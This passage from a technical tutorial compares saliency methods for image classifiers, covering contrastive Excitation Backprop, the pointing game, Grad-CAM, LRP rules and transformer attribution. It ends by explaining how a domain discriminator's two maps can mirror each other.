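The example network has just two classes, so the second version amounts to subtracting the "cow" map from the "horse" map. The differences are 0.243 for the animal, −0.043 for the grass and −0.2 for the mark, so again only the animal remains. Subtracting "horse" from "cow" leaves 0.043 for the grass and 0.2 for the mark, whereas negating the weights left only the mark, so whether the grass appears as evidence for "cow" depends on what the user subtracts.

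Both versions are valid, but they answer different questions. Comparing two named classes is more useful for explaining why a classifier chose one over the other, while using negated weights does not require choosing a rival class. A reference can also come from data. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds maps from the differences between an image's features and those of a reference group.

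### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to measure how well maps separate one object from its surroundings. For each class present in a picture, they give the method that class's label and find the highest point of the map. The point is a hit if it falls on an object of that class and a miss otherwise. They calculate accuracy, the fraction of points that are hits, for each class and then average over the classes so that common objects don't dominate the result.

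The comparison is lenient in three ways. A map doesn't have to cover the whole object. The classifier doesn't have to recognise the object, because the researchers supply the label. They accept points up to 15 pixels outside the object, to limit the disadvantage of coarse maps such as CAM's, which have 7 positions along the shorter side.

They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC07, with boxes around the labelled objects, and 40,137 from MS COCO, with outlines. Many pictures show one big object in the middle, which makes the game trivial, so they also reported results on a difficult subset, where the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The table gives the accuracies for GoogleNet in per cent.

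| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| MWP | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| c-MWP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The method in the first row needs no classifier, yet it scores within ten points of plain MWP on the full VOC07 set, so the difficult pictures are more informative. On those, the contrastive map (c-MWP) scored about 12 points higher than the plain one on VOC07 and 11 points higher on COCO. It was the best method in 69 of COCO's 80 classes and did especially well on small objects such as remote controls and ties. Its advantage varied with the network. On CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, c-MWP scored 78.7% on all of VOC07, and the plain gradient scored 78.6%.

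Tests of variants on the difficult VOC07 pictures suggest that the gain comes from the equal totals. When Zhang and colleagues removed the factor Zᵢ, so that neurons passed on unscaled contributions instead of shares, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre. Computing the two unscaled maps separately and scaling each to a total of one just before subtracting raised accuracy only to 58.1%. Both variants did worse than plain MWP, which uses no subtraction, so subtracting without proper scaling can reduce accuracy.

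Contrast also works with some other methods. Deconvolution, an older technique that passes a signal down and discards its negative parts at each ReLU, improved from 49.4% to 67.7% with a scaled contrast. Contrast is useless for gradient maps because they record only the size of each gradient, which is the same for a class and its dual, so the subtraction gives zero everywhere.

All these networks date from 2014 and 2015, so the scores are best treated as historical. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reports a rerun with new code that included Grad-CAM, a method that weights a late layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the chosen output and adds them up. On VGG16, c-MWP scored 79.9% on all of VOC07 and 66.5% on the difficult pictures, almost exactly the 2016 figures, but Grad-CAM reached 86.6% and 74.0%. On the newer ResNet-50 the two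 were nearly equal, at 90.7% and 82.1% for c-MWP and 90.4% and 82.3% for Grad-CAM. The benefit of contrast held up better than the 2016 ranking, since plain MWP scored only 84.4% and 70.8% on ResNet-50.

### Why the ranking reverses for boxes

Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to draw a box around the main object in about 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, the large collection on which these classifiers were trained. They kept the positions whose value exceeded some multiple of the map's average and drew the tightest box around them. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

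Plain MWP now had an error rate of 38.7% and c-MWP one of 57.0%. CAM was in between at 48.1%.

The contrastive map does badly on the box test because it tends to keep only the most distinctive part of an object. For a dog, it might highlight only the head, since the subtraction is likely to remove the torso and legs, which dogs share with many other animals. If a box around the head covers a quarter of the box around the dog, the overlap is only 0.25 and the box test counts an error. The pointing game still counts a hit, because the map's highest point is on the dog.

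The thresholds support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used separate pictures to choose the best multiple from 0 to 10 for each method. The best was 1.5 for MWP and 0 for c-MWP, which means drawing the box around every position with a positive value. Lowering the threshold further could not make the box bigger, because c-MWP had already removed the parts of the object with negative differences.

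In a third experiment, contrast lowered accuracy overall but raised it for small regions. The researchers used their 18,000-tag classifier to match phrases from photo captions to regions. They averaged the maps for the words in each phrase and used the result to rank about 500 candidate regions. The top-ranked region was right for 28.5% of phrases with MWP and 26.2% with c-MWP. Among regions smaller than a quarter of the picture, accuracy was 15.0% with MWP and 21.2% with c-MWP.

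A phrase counted as found if any of the top five regions was right. By this measure, contrast lowered the rate for people from 68.6% to 63.5%, but raised it for clothing from 37.7% to 47.6%, for body parts from 16.1% to 24.5%, and for scenes from 54.5% to 61.0%. The subtraction therefore doesn't remove backgrounds as such, since the background can be the most distinctive evidence when the chosen output is itself a kind of scene.

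### Finding the object and finding the evidence

All three experiments compare maps with regions that people have marked, so none of them measures faithfulness. If a classifier relied on grass to recognise horses, the pointing game would count a faithful map as a miss. A method that always pointed to the horse would score higher, even though its maps would misrepresent what the classifier used.

Two of the failures that Zhang and colleagues show may be cases of this. The map for "sink" highlights the tap in one picture, and the map for "skis" highlights the ski poles in another. They attribute both to objects that often appear together, and describe the attention on the tap as false. But a classifier trained on such photographs may well use taps to recognise sinks, in which case the map would be correct about the classifier and still get the same score.

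Khakzar and colleagues point out that a high score in the pointing game doesn't guarantee that the maps differ between classes. In their restricted version, they make a map only for the highest-scoring class in each picture and compare its highest point with every labelled object in turn. If the maps depend on the class, accuracy should fall sharply, because one map can't point to several objects. On VOC07 pictures with more than one class, Grad-CAM fell from 74.1% in the ordinary game to 48.9% in the restricted one. The rule that Excitation Backprop uses fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%, which suggests that its maps had been pointing to the same object whichever class they were made for. Khakzar and colleagues did not test the contrastive version, so their results don't show whether subtraction restores the lost class information.

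*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends using the pointing game alongside the Alteration Game, which tests whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier, regardless of what a person would have marked. A map that fails the pointing game but passes the Alteration Game may highlight an unexpected cue that works well. In domain analysis, the images that produce such maps are often worth examining first.

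## Choosing a method for the network at hand

Zhang and colleagues designed Excitation Backprop for convolutional networks with ReLUs, where no activation is negative. Many current vision models are transformers, which don't meet that condition, and some models are available only as a service that returns class scores. Among the alternatives, Grad-CAM passes a gradient from the output down to one late layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes down the output's score, dividing it among the neurons of each layer in turn. Masking methods measure how the output changes when parts of the picture are missing, without passing anything down.

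### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A class activation map (CAM) requires no backward pass. In a network with average pooling over Z positions just before the class weights, the class score (leaving out the bias) is

y = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵤ Aₖ(u) = (1/Z) Σᵤ CAM(u)

CAM applies directly to networks whose class score is the average of the class's map. Other networks need new upper layers and retraining first. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports a classification error of 33.4% for a VGG16 modified this way, compared with 30.4% for the original.

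Grad-CAM works on the original network by using average gradients in place of the class weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u)

Grad-CAM(u) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u))

In a CAM network the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. In other networks, Grad-CAM needs only gradients and a layer that keeps the image's spatial layout. The output it explains can be a class, a word in a caption, or the answer to a question.

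Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can misplace evidence if the layers above weight positions differently. Suppose a feature map for stripes has activations of 4 on the left and 2 on the right, and a fully connected layer gives these positions weights of 1 and −0.6. The left adds 4 to the class score and the right subtracts 1.2. The average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives the left 0.8 and the right 0.4, and the right appears to support the class even though it lowers the score.

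To show evidence against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them. For finer detail, they multiply the enlarged map by the result of guided backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method. They point out that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical pictures for different classes, so the fine detail in the combined map provides little information about the chosen class.

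Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by hiding patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how much the class score changed. The maps' rank correlation with these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive Excitation Backprop and 0.208 for CAM. None of these is high, so the maps are at best a rough guide to which patches matter. In another test, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still fell on the animals. They call this robustness, but it also means a map can look convincing for a class that the network gives almost no probability.

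Zunino and colleagues used Grad-CAM, not Excitation Backprop, in their retraining experiments, so those results may not hold for other kinds of maps.

### The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score y at the output, where Excitation Backprop starts with a probability of 1. Each neuron then divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If i is the parent and j the child, as before, the basic rule is

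Rⱼ = Σᵢ (aⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

The relevance within each layer adds up to y, apart from any share that goes to biases. LRP researchers call this conservation. Programs add a small number ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Negative contributions stay in the sum, so relevance can be negative.

The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (α (aⱼwⱼᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖᵢ)⁺ − β (aⱼwⱼᵢ)⁻ / Σₖ (aₖwₖᵢ)⁻) Rᵢ

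Here (·)⁺ keeps a positive contribution and sets a negative one to zero, (·)⁻ gives the size of a negative contribution, and α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 removes the second term and leaves the z+ rule. If activations are non-negative, a contribution is positive only when its weight is positive, so the remaining fraction is exactly the P(j | i) of Excitation Backprop:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ P(j | i) Rᵢ

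This is the formula for marginal winning probabilities, except that it starts from y, so the LRP map is y times the Excitation Backprop map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which gives a game-theoretic account of these methods, also lists Excitation Backprop as this special case. Its version of the rule counts a positive bias as a contribution, whereas Facebook's code for Excitation Backprop drops biases, so programs that follow these two versions can give slightly different maps.

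Another option, the γ-rule, replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺. It equals the basic rule when γ is zero and approaches the z+ rule as γ becomes very large. The table shows the results of the four rules on the invented "horse" network from earlier, whose score is 5.5.

| Rule | Animal | Grass | Caption mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (z+) | 2.91 | 2.59 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Basic | 4.80 | 2.70 | −2.00 | 5.5 |
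| γ = 0.25 | 4.28 | 2.66 | −1.44 | 5.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 11.63 | 3.77 | −12.65 | 2.75 |

In this small network, the basic rule gives exactly the change in the score from removing each input, including the rise of 2 from removing the caption mark. This works only because every ReLU stays active whichever input we remove. In deep networks the basic rule tends to give noisy maps, and the γ-rule reduces the noise by giving positive contributions more weight.

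With α = 2 and β = 1, the relevance values have the right signs but the wrong sizes. The caption mark gets a larger value than the animal, though it affects the score less. The total is also wrong, because two of the hidden neurons have no negative contributions and pass on twice their relevance. The condition α − β = 1 conserves relevance only at neurons that have contributions of both signs.

### Methods that take many passes

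The feedback network of Cao and colleagues (2015) needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the methods so far need at most a few. It adds a switch to each hidden neuron and repeatedly adjusts the switches to raise the chosen class's score while keeping few neurons on. Like Selective Tuning, it changes the network's activity, so its map describes the network after the adjustment rather than its original response.

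RISE, a masking method, needs no access to the weights. It hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records the class's output each time. If F is that output, x the picture, M₁ to M_N the masks and m the average fraction of the picture that they leave visible, the map is

RISE(u) = (1 / (N m)) Σᵢ F(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(u)

The value at a position is roughly the average output over all trials in which that position was visible. For the "horse" network, using the score as F and trying all eight combinations of visible inputs, the values are 5.15 for the animal, 4.10 for the grass and 2.00 for the caption mark. The mark's value is positive even though the mark lowers the score. Its harmful effect is apparent only when we compare its value with the higher average over all eight trials, 2.88.

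A search can find important regions more efficiently than random masks. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into 64 regions and looks for the order of revealing them that restores the class's probability fastest. On ResNet-101, a greedy search, which adds the most helpful region at each step, took about 4,080 forward passes per picture and scored 0.841 out of 1. Starting the search from a promising set of regions reduced this to about 3,730 passes and raised the score to 0.848. Such searches did much better than RISE and other older methods, but part of their advantage comes from trying to maximise the same quantity the test measures, which is how fast the probability returns as regions appear.

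### What breaks in a vision transformer

A standard vision transformer adds a class token to the patch tokens, and its last layer computes the class scores from this token. A map of the transformer's attention weights alone doesn't explain an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which different attention weights led to almost the same predictions.

Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. If Aₗ is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its parallel attention heads, then

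Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁

starting from R₀ = I. The identity matrix I represents the residual path, which carries each token past the attention layer unchanged. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix. This is a random walk from the top of the network to the patches, as in Excitation Backprop, but no step depends on the chosen class. "Dog" and "cat" therefore get the same map.

Passing a class score down through the whole transformer is harder, for four reasons.

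Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's values, which makes some activations negative. A negative activation with a negative weight makes a positive contribution, so leaving out negative weights no longer leaves out the evidence against the class. The shift that Zhang and colleagues use for tanh doesn't help, because values on the residual path have no fixed lower limit.

Attention multiplies the attention weights A by the values V, and both depend on the image. The rules for linear layers assume fixed weights, so they don't determine how to divide the credit between A and V. The softmax that produces A is also nonlinear.

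Layer normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of its inputs. For example, 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do 6 and 2. If multiplying all the inputs by a constant leaves a function's output unchanged, the products of each input and its gradient sum to zero. Any method that scores inputs by multiplying them by ordinary gradients therefore gives this layer's inputs scores that sum to zero.

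When the two values added at a residual connection nearly cancel, splitting the relevance in proportion to them can produce very large shares of opposite sign. For example, 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, and dividing each by that sum gives shares of 50 and −49 times the relevance. To avoid this division, current programs carry a modified gradient through the addition and multiply by the activations only when they read out the map.

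*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. It treats the attention weights and layer normalisation's standard deviation as constants during the backward pass, so all the credit flows through the values V. The resulting map explains the output given the attention pattern, but not why the network attended to particular patches.

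### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give the attention pattern a share of the credit as well. They use the basic rule or the γ-rule for linear layers, and pass relevance unchanged through activation functions and the division in layer normalisation. Where attention multiplies A by V, each product gives half of its relevance to each factor. For the softmax they use a local linear approximation. If xᵢ is an input, sᵢ the corresponding output and R′ᵢ the relevance arriving at that output, the input receives

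Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

For example, a softmax with inputs of 2 and 0 outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. They consider the 0.76 assigned to a bias rather than lost, but it is still missing from the relevance that reaches the image.

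The AttnLRP paper tested the maps on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, by replacing image patches. With a faithful map, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant patches are replaced first and slowly when the least relevant are replaced first. Each method's score is the area between these two curves, so higher is better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, the masking method KernelSHAP scored 4.71, and attention rollout scored 1.31. LRP with constant attention weights scored 2.53 with the basic rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. Most of the improvement over earlier LRP therefore came from the γ-rule, and the new treatment of attention added little on this network.

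Implementations of LRP for transformers may differ substantially. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early versions applied the rules only inside attention blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions also ignore positional encoding, the numbers that record each token's place in the input, and so lose the relevance that belongs to position. That relevance would matter for a classifier that uses position as a shortcut, like the network that separated stars from moons by where they appeared.

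### Transformers with windows, merging or linear attention

AttnLRP's attention rules cover the standard design, in which every token can attend to every other. Many newer vision transformers use other designs. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, PVT-v2 attends to a reduced grid, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that takes less compute.

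Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, sort the operations of these networks into four types and give each type one rule:

- Linear maps use the γ-rule, normally with γ = 0.25.
- Products of two quantities that depend on the picture treat one factor as constant and send all the relevance through the other.
- Normalisations and gates treat the divisor or the gate as constant.
- Rearrangements, such as cutting the picture into windows, copy the relevance to wherever each value came from.

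Merging four tokens needs no rule of its own because it joins their values into one list and applies a linear map. An operation outside the four types would need a fifth rule. The backward pass starts from the class score and runs through the network once.

HiLRP treats the attention weights as constants because, in its researchers' test, this kept 82% of the relevance in the map, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 29%. The researchers therefore call AttnLRP's maps a contrast-enhanced heuristic. Achtibat and colleagues would answer that the missing relevance belongs to the bias. Either way, a user can't read the values in AttnLRP's map as parts that add up to the full score.

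The more serious problem is running AttnLRP on a network for which it has no rules. On four of five such networks, the relevance at the input added up to zero, and on Swin-B it added up to about three times the class score. The highest point of these maps still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of pictures, so a user who only looked at the maps would not notice the error. Nishankar and colleagues found that a single normalisation layer without the right rule is enough to make the total zero. Comparing the sum of the map with the class score can catch such errors and takes little computation.

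HiLRP's own totals ranged from 13% to 77% of the score, so it conserves the score only approximately at the pixel level. A further test compared both methods with Shapley values, which average each region's effect over many orders of revealing the regions. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T the two methods were about equal, at 0.53 and 0.52, so HiLRP is most useful on networks where Grad-CAM fails.

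### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* extends the random walk of Excitation Backprop to negative weights. Two players move backwards from the output. After a positive weight the same player continues, and after a negative weight the turn passes to the opponent. The attribution of a neuron is

R = y (Γ₊ − Γ₋)

where Γ₊ and Γ₋ are the expected weighted numbers of visits on each player's turn. A path with two negative weights returns to the first player, so the method counts the support that Excitation Backprop misses when a region inhibits a neuron that inhibits the output. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that this game gives the same map as the αβ-rule.

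The game also has a temperature τ, which controls how evenly the players spread over the possible moves. Each move has a probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. For two moves with contributions of 6 and 2, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 1, but 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 0.5. In transformers, the method treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants.

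On 565 test pictures for ViT-B/16, the version tuned for localisation placed 71% of its relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for AttnLRP and for LRP with the γ-rule. But removing the parts of the picture that AttnLRP ranked most relevant lowered the output faster than removing those the tuned version ranked highest. The researchers acknowledge that sharper maps can leave out evidence that the network used outside the object. This is a serious drawback for domain analysis, because the cue is often in the background. A τ of 1, or AttnLRP, is safer for that purpose than the setting with the best localisation score.

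### Whether rankings carry over

The four HiLRP researchers and a fifth colleague also compared 13 methods across architectures in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026). They used eight trained networks and the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. The methods included Grad-CAM, attention rollout, AttnLRP, RISE and several based on gradients, but not Excitation Backprop. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16.

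The researchers measured localisation, faithfulness, stability under small changes to the picture, concentration and running time. They first scored localisation with the pointing game, using boxes around the objects, but the boxes were so large that random points landed inside them 61% of the time. A stricter measure was the fraction of the map's total inside the object's outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map. The table compares Grad-CAM and VarGrad on both measures. VarGrad maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the picture.

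| Network | Type | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Windowed attention | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Local and global attention | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and transformer | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
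| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The methods' rankings on one network only weakly matched their rankings on another. Using the box measure, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation), and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Grad-CAM tied for best on ResNet-50 but came last on EfficientViT-B2 among the methods that run on every network. The HiLRP paper attributes this failure to a missing final feature map, but the benchmark researchers found that the network does have one, with 7 by 7 positions. They observed that the map's activations were unusually even across the picture, and suggest that linear attention spreads information too widely for Grad-CAM to locate it.

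Stability also depended on the network. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position using higher derivatives, was very stable on ResNet-50 but erratic on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a number that can come close to zero when all tokens interact. Ordinary Grad-CAM had an instability of 1.94 on ViT-B/16 with one program and 0.27 with another that used a slightly different set-up. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat and hardly better than chance at finding the object.

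The benchmark is little help in choosing the most faithful method. Its main faithfulness measure is the correlation between the scores in a map and the change in the network's output when parts of the picture are altered. Every method averaged between −0.07 and 0.09, but results for individual pictures varied by about 0.23, so the measure could not distinguish the methods. A second measure was also inconclusive. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This may have put LRP and other signed methods at a disadvantage. The networks differ in size as well as architecture, so architecture alone may not explain the exact differences between them.

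HiLRP doesn't provide independent confirmation. Most of its scores for the older methods are identical to the benchmark's, even though HiLRP reports using 100 pictures for the comparison and the benchmark used 1,000.

### Matching the method to the case

Running time is rarely a reason to choose one gradient-based method over another. Averaged over the networks each method ran on, Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per picture, VarGrad 40 and AttnLRP 57. RISE took 670 milliseconds, and hiding one patch at a time took 11 seconds. Any of these methods is fast enough for a few hundred pictures, but a million would take about seven hours with Grad-CAM and about eight days with RISE.

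The size of the suspected cue matters more, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't isolate a small one. Signed maps are useful when a cue might count against a class, as the caption mark does for "horse". The choices in the table are based mainly on how the methods work and on localisation results, so it is sensible to run a second method of a different type on a sample of pictures.

| Network | Access | Resolution needed | Negative evidence | Cost | Method |
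|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, average pooling before the class scores | Weights | Coarse | Not needed | One forward pass | CAM, or Grad-CAM for the same map |
| Other convolutional | Weights | Coarse | Not needed | About 27 ms | Grad-CAM |
| Convolutional with ReLUs | Weights | Finer than the last layer | Not needed | About two backward passes | Excitation Backprop, plain and contrastive |
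| Convolutional | Weights | Fine | Needed | About one backward pass | LRP with the γ-rule |
| Standard vision transformer | Weights | Coarse | Not needed | About 27 ms | Grad-CAM |
| Standard vision transformer | Weights | Single patches or finer | Needed | About 57 ms | AttnLRP with the γ-rule |
| Transformer with windows or merging | Weights | Coarse | Not needed | About 27 ms | Grad-CAM |
| Transformer with linear attention | Weights | Fine | Not needed | About 40 ms | VarGrad |
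| Transformer with windows, merging or linear attention | Weights | Fine | Needed | About one backward pass | HiLRP, after comparing the map's sum with the score |
| Any | Outputs only | Coarse | Visible only against the average | About 0.7 s, thousands of passes | RISE |
| Any | Outputs only | A short list of regions | Not needed | About 1,500 to 4,000 passes | Region search |

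## Finding the regions that distinguish two domains

A domain discriminator has one output for each domain, so its attention maps should mark what visibly separates the domains.

### Training and checking a discriminator

1. Collect images of the same classes from both domains, with equal numbers for each class and domain.
2. Train a classifier to name the domain.
3. Measure its accuracy on held-out images.
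4. Compute a map for each domain label on every held-out image, including the label that is wrong for that image.

Using equal numbers of images of each class from both domains stops a discriminator from using the class to predict the domain. *Syn2Real* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2018) describes a benchmark with 152,397 rendered pictures and 55,388 photographs from the same 12 classes. Knives make up about 9% of the rendered pictures and 4% of the photographs, while cars make up 8% and 19%. A discriminator trained on all these images could gain some accuracy just by recognising knives and cars.

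Having more images from one domain can also spoil the maps. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, studied a network that predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces. When one answer was much more common in training, the average Grad-CAM map for that answer often highlighted only the corners or was blank. They suggest that the network gave the common answer by default, without using the face. The problem began at splits of roughly 60 to 40, and the full Syn2Real sets are more uneven, at 73 to 27. Giving rarer answers more weight in training largely solved it.

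The held-out images need to show different objects from the training images. Peng and colleagues rendered 1,907 3D models from 20 viewpoints under four light directions, so a random split would put pictures of the same object on both sides, and the discriminator could score well by memorising objects. With medical scans, the equivalent precaution is to split by patient.

If held-out accuracy is close to chance, the maps have nothing to explain. High accuracy is common, but it doesn't prove that the domains differ in content. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify each image's source dataset, and accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of 20 combinations of datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, note that in one three-way test the network scored 84.7%, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. A network with 7,000 parameters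 still reached 72.4%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of this accuracy to image size. Datasets differ in their typical resolution, and resizing images to a common size leaves slight traces that a network can detect. Their networks did well even on computer-generated patterns with no objects or scenes. When they grouped real images by features that are less sensitive to resizing, the groups matched the datasets little better than chance.

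Such a trace can cover the whole picture, so a map can't isolate it as a region. It could affect Syn2Real too, because some of the photographs are crops only 70 pixels wide and have to be enlarged about threefold to fit VGG16's usual input. Choosing images of similar original size from both domains helps avoid this problem. As another check, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reduces each image to one kind of information and trains a new discriminator on the result. A depth map, for example, keeps the spatial layout but discards texture, so the new discriminator's accuracy indicates how much the layout alone separates the datasets.

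### The experiment with rendered and real images

Zunino and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell Syn2Real's rendered pictures from its photographs, and made maps for both labels on images from both domains. They concluded that the evidence for the correct domain depends on the context, and the evidence for the wrong domain on the object. In the rendered pictures, for example, the white background was evidence for "rendered" and the object was evidence for "real". The pattern was the same in the photographs, where the busy background was evidence for "real".

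This finding is based on example pictures of motorcycles, cars and horses. The researchers don't report how often the pattern occurred or how accurate the discriminator was, and they don't name the map method when describing the experiment.

The result for backgrounds is plausible given how Peng and colleagues made the images. The rendering program placed the camera so that the whole object was visible with a margin around it, while the photographs are crops that include some of the original surroundings. The result for objects is stranger, because it would mean that a rendered car looks like evidence for a photograph and a photographed car looks like evidence for a rendering. This may be due to how a two-way classifier works rather than to the cars themselves.

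### Why one map may be the complement of the other

Let wₖ be the weight from feature map k to "rendered" and vₖ its weight to "real". In the class activation formula, the value of a region is the sum of its activations multiplied by these weights. If vₖ = −wₖ for every feature map, then

CAM_real(u) = Σₖ vₖAₖ(u) = −Σₖ wₖAₖ(u) = −CAM_rendered(u)

The second map is then the first with its signs reversed, and it adds no information about the picture.

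Ordinary training pushes the weights towards this arrangement. Let p be the probability that the softmax gives to "rendered", let t be 1 for a rendered picture and 0 for a photograph, and let āₖ be the average activation of feature map k. The gradients of the usual loss, cross-entropy, are

∂L/∂wₖ = (p − t) āₖ

∂L/∂vₖ = −(p − t) āₖ

Each training step therefore changes the two weights by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum stays at its small random starting value unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights, and so their sum, towards zero. VGG16 has more layers between its feature maps and its outputs, but the two outputs share them. If the final weights are opposites, the two outputs' gradients are also opposites at every lower layer, and so are Grad-CAM's two maps before it removes negative values.

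Measurements on classifiers with more than two classes fit this argument. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The cosine of the angle between the weights of any two classes approached −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. Their networks had at least ten classes, but for two classes the formula gives −1, which means the weights point in exactly opposite directions. Some discriminators have a single output z, positive for one domain and negative for the other. Zhang, Bieri and Günther make the map for the negative label from −z, so in that case the two maps are opposites by definition.

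A made-up discriminator shows how this could produce Zunino and colleagues' pattern. It has one feature map for plain surfaces and one for clutter, with weights of 1 and −1 for "rendered" and −1 and 1 for "real". A white background has activations of 4 and 0, and a busy one has 0 and 3. The object has activations of 2 and 2 in both pictures, so its contributions to each score cancel out. Programs often rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it, as in the last two columns.

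| Picture | Map for | Background | Object | Background, scaled | Object, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | "Rendered" | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rendered | "Real" | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph | "Rendered" | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph | "Real" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scaled maps reproduce all four observations, even though the discriminator ignores the object.

Other methods can have the same problem. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero before scaling, so its maps for the wrong labels would be blank here. But if the object had a value of just 0.1 for "real", scaling would make it as bright in the "real" map as the white background, with a value of 4, is in the "rendered" map. Excitation Backprop uses only positive weights, so its two maps are not opposites. In the rendered picture, it still gives the object all the probability for "real", because the clutter neurons are active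 only there.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, saw a similar effect in a bird species classifier. When the classifier gave two species high probabilities for the same picture, their ordinary Grad-CAM maps were much alike. The maps became almost complementary when the researchers subtracted a weighted mix of the other classes' maps from each. When they subtracted only the strongest rival's map, each map was the inverse of the other. A two-way discriminator's weights already contain this comparison, since only the difference between its two scores matters.

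A user can check for the problem by computing the cosine between the two sets of final weights. A value near −1 means the second map is redundant. The separate maps can still be unreliable at other values. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can distort class activation maps.

Subtracting one map from the other before any scaling removes this distortion. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) do this in *Divisive Decisions*. To test it, they trained two-class networks whose maps for the correct class misleadingly highlighted the edges of the image. In their example X-rays, the difference map highlighted the chest or a medical device instead. For a domain discriminator, a single difference map that keeps its signs and original values is more informative than two separately scaled maps. In the invented example,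 it would give the object a value of zero.

### Controls for the object's role

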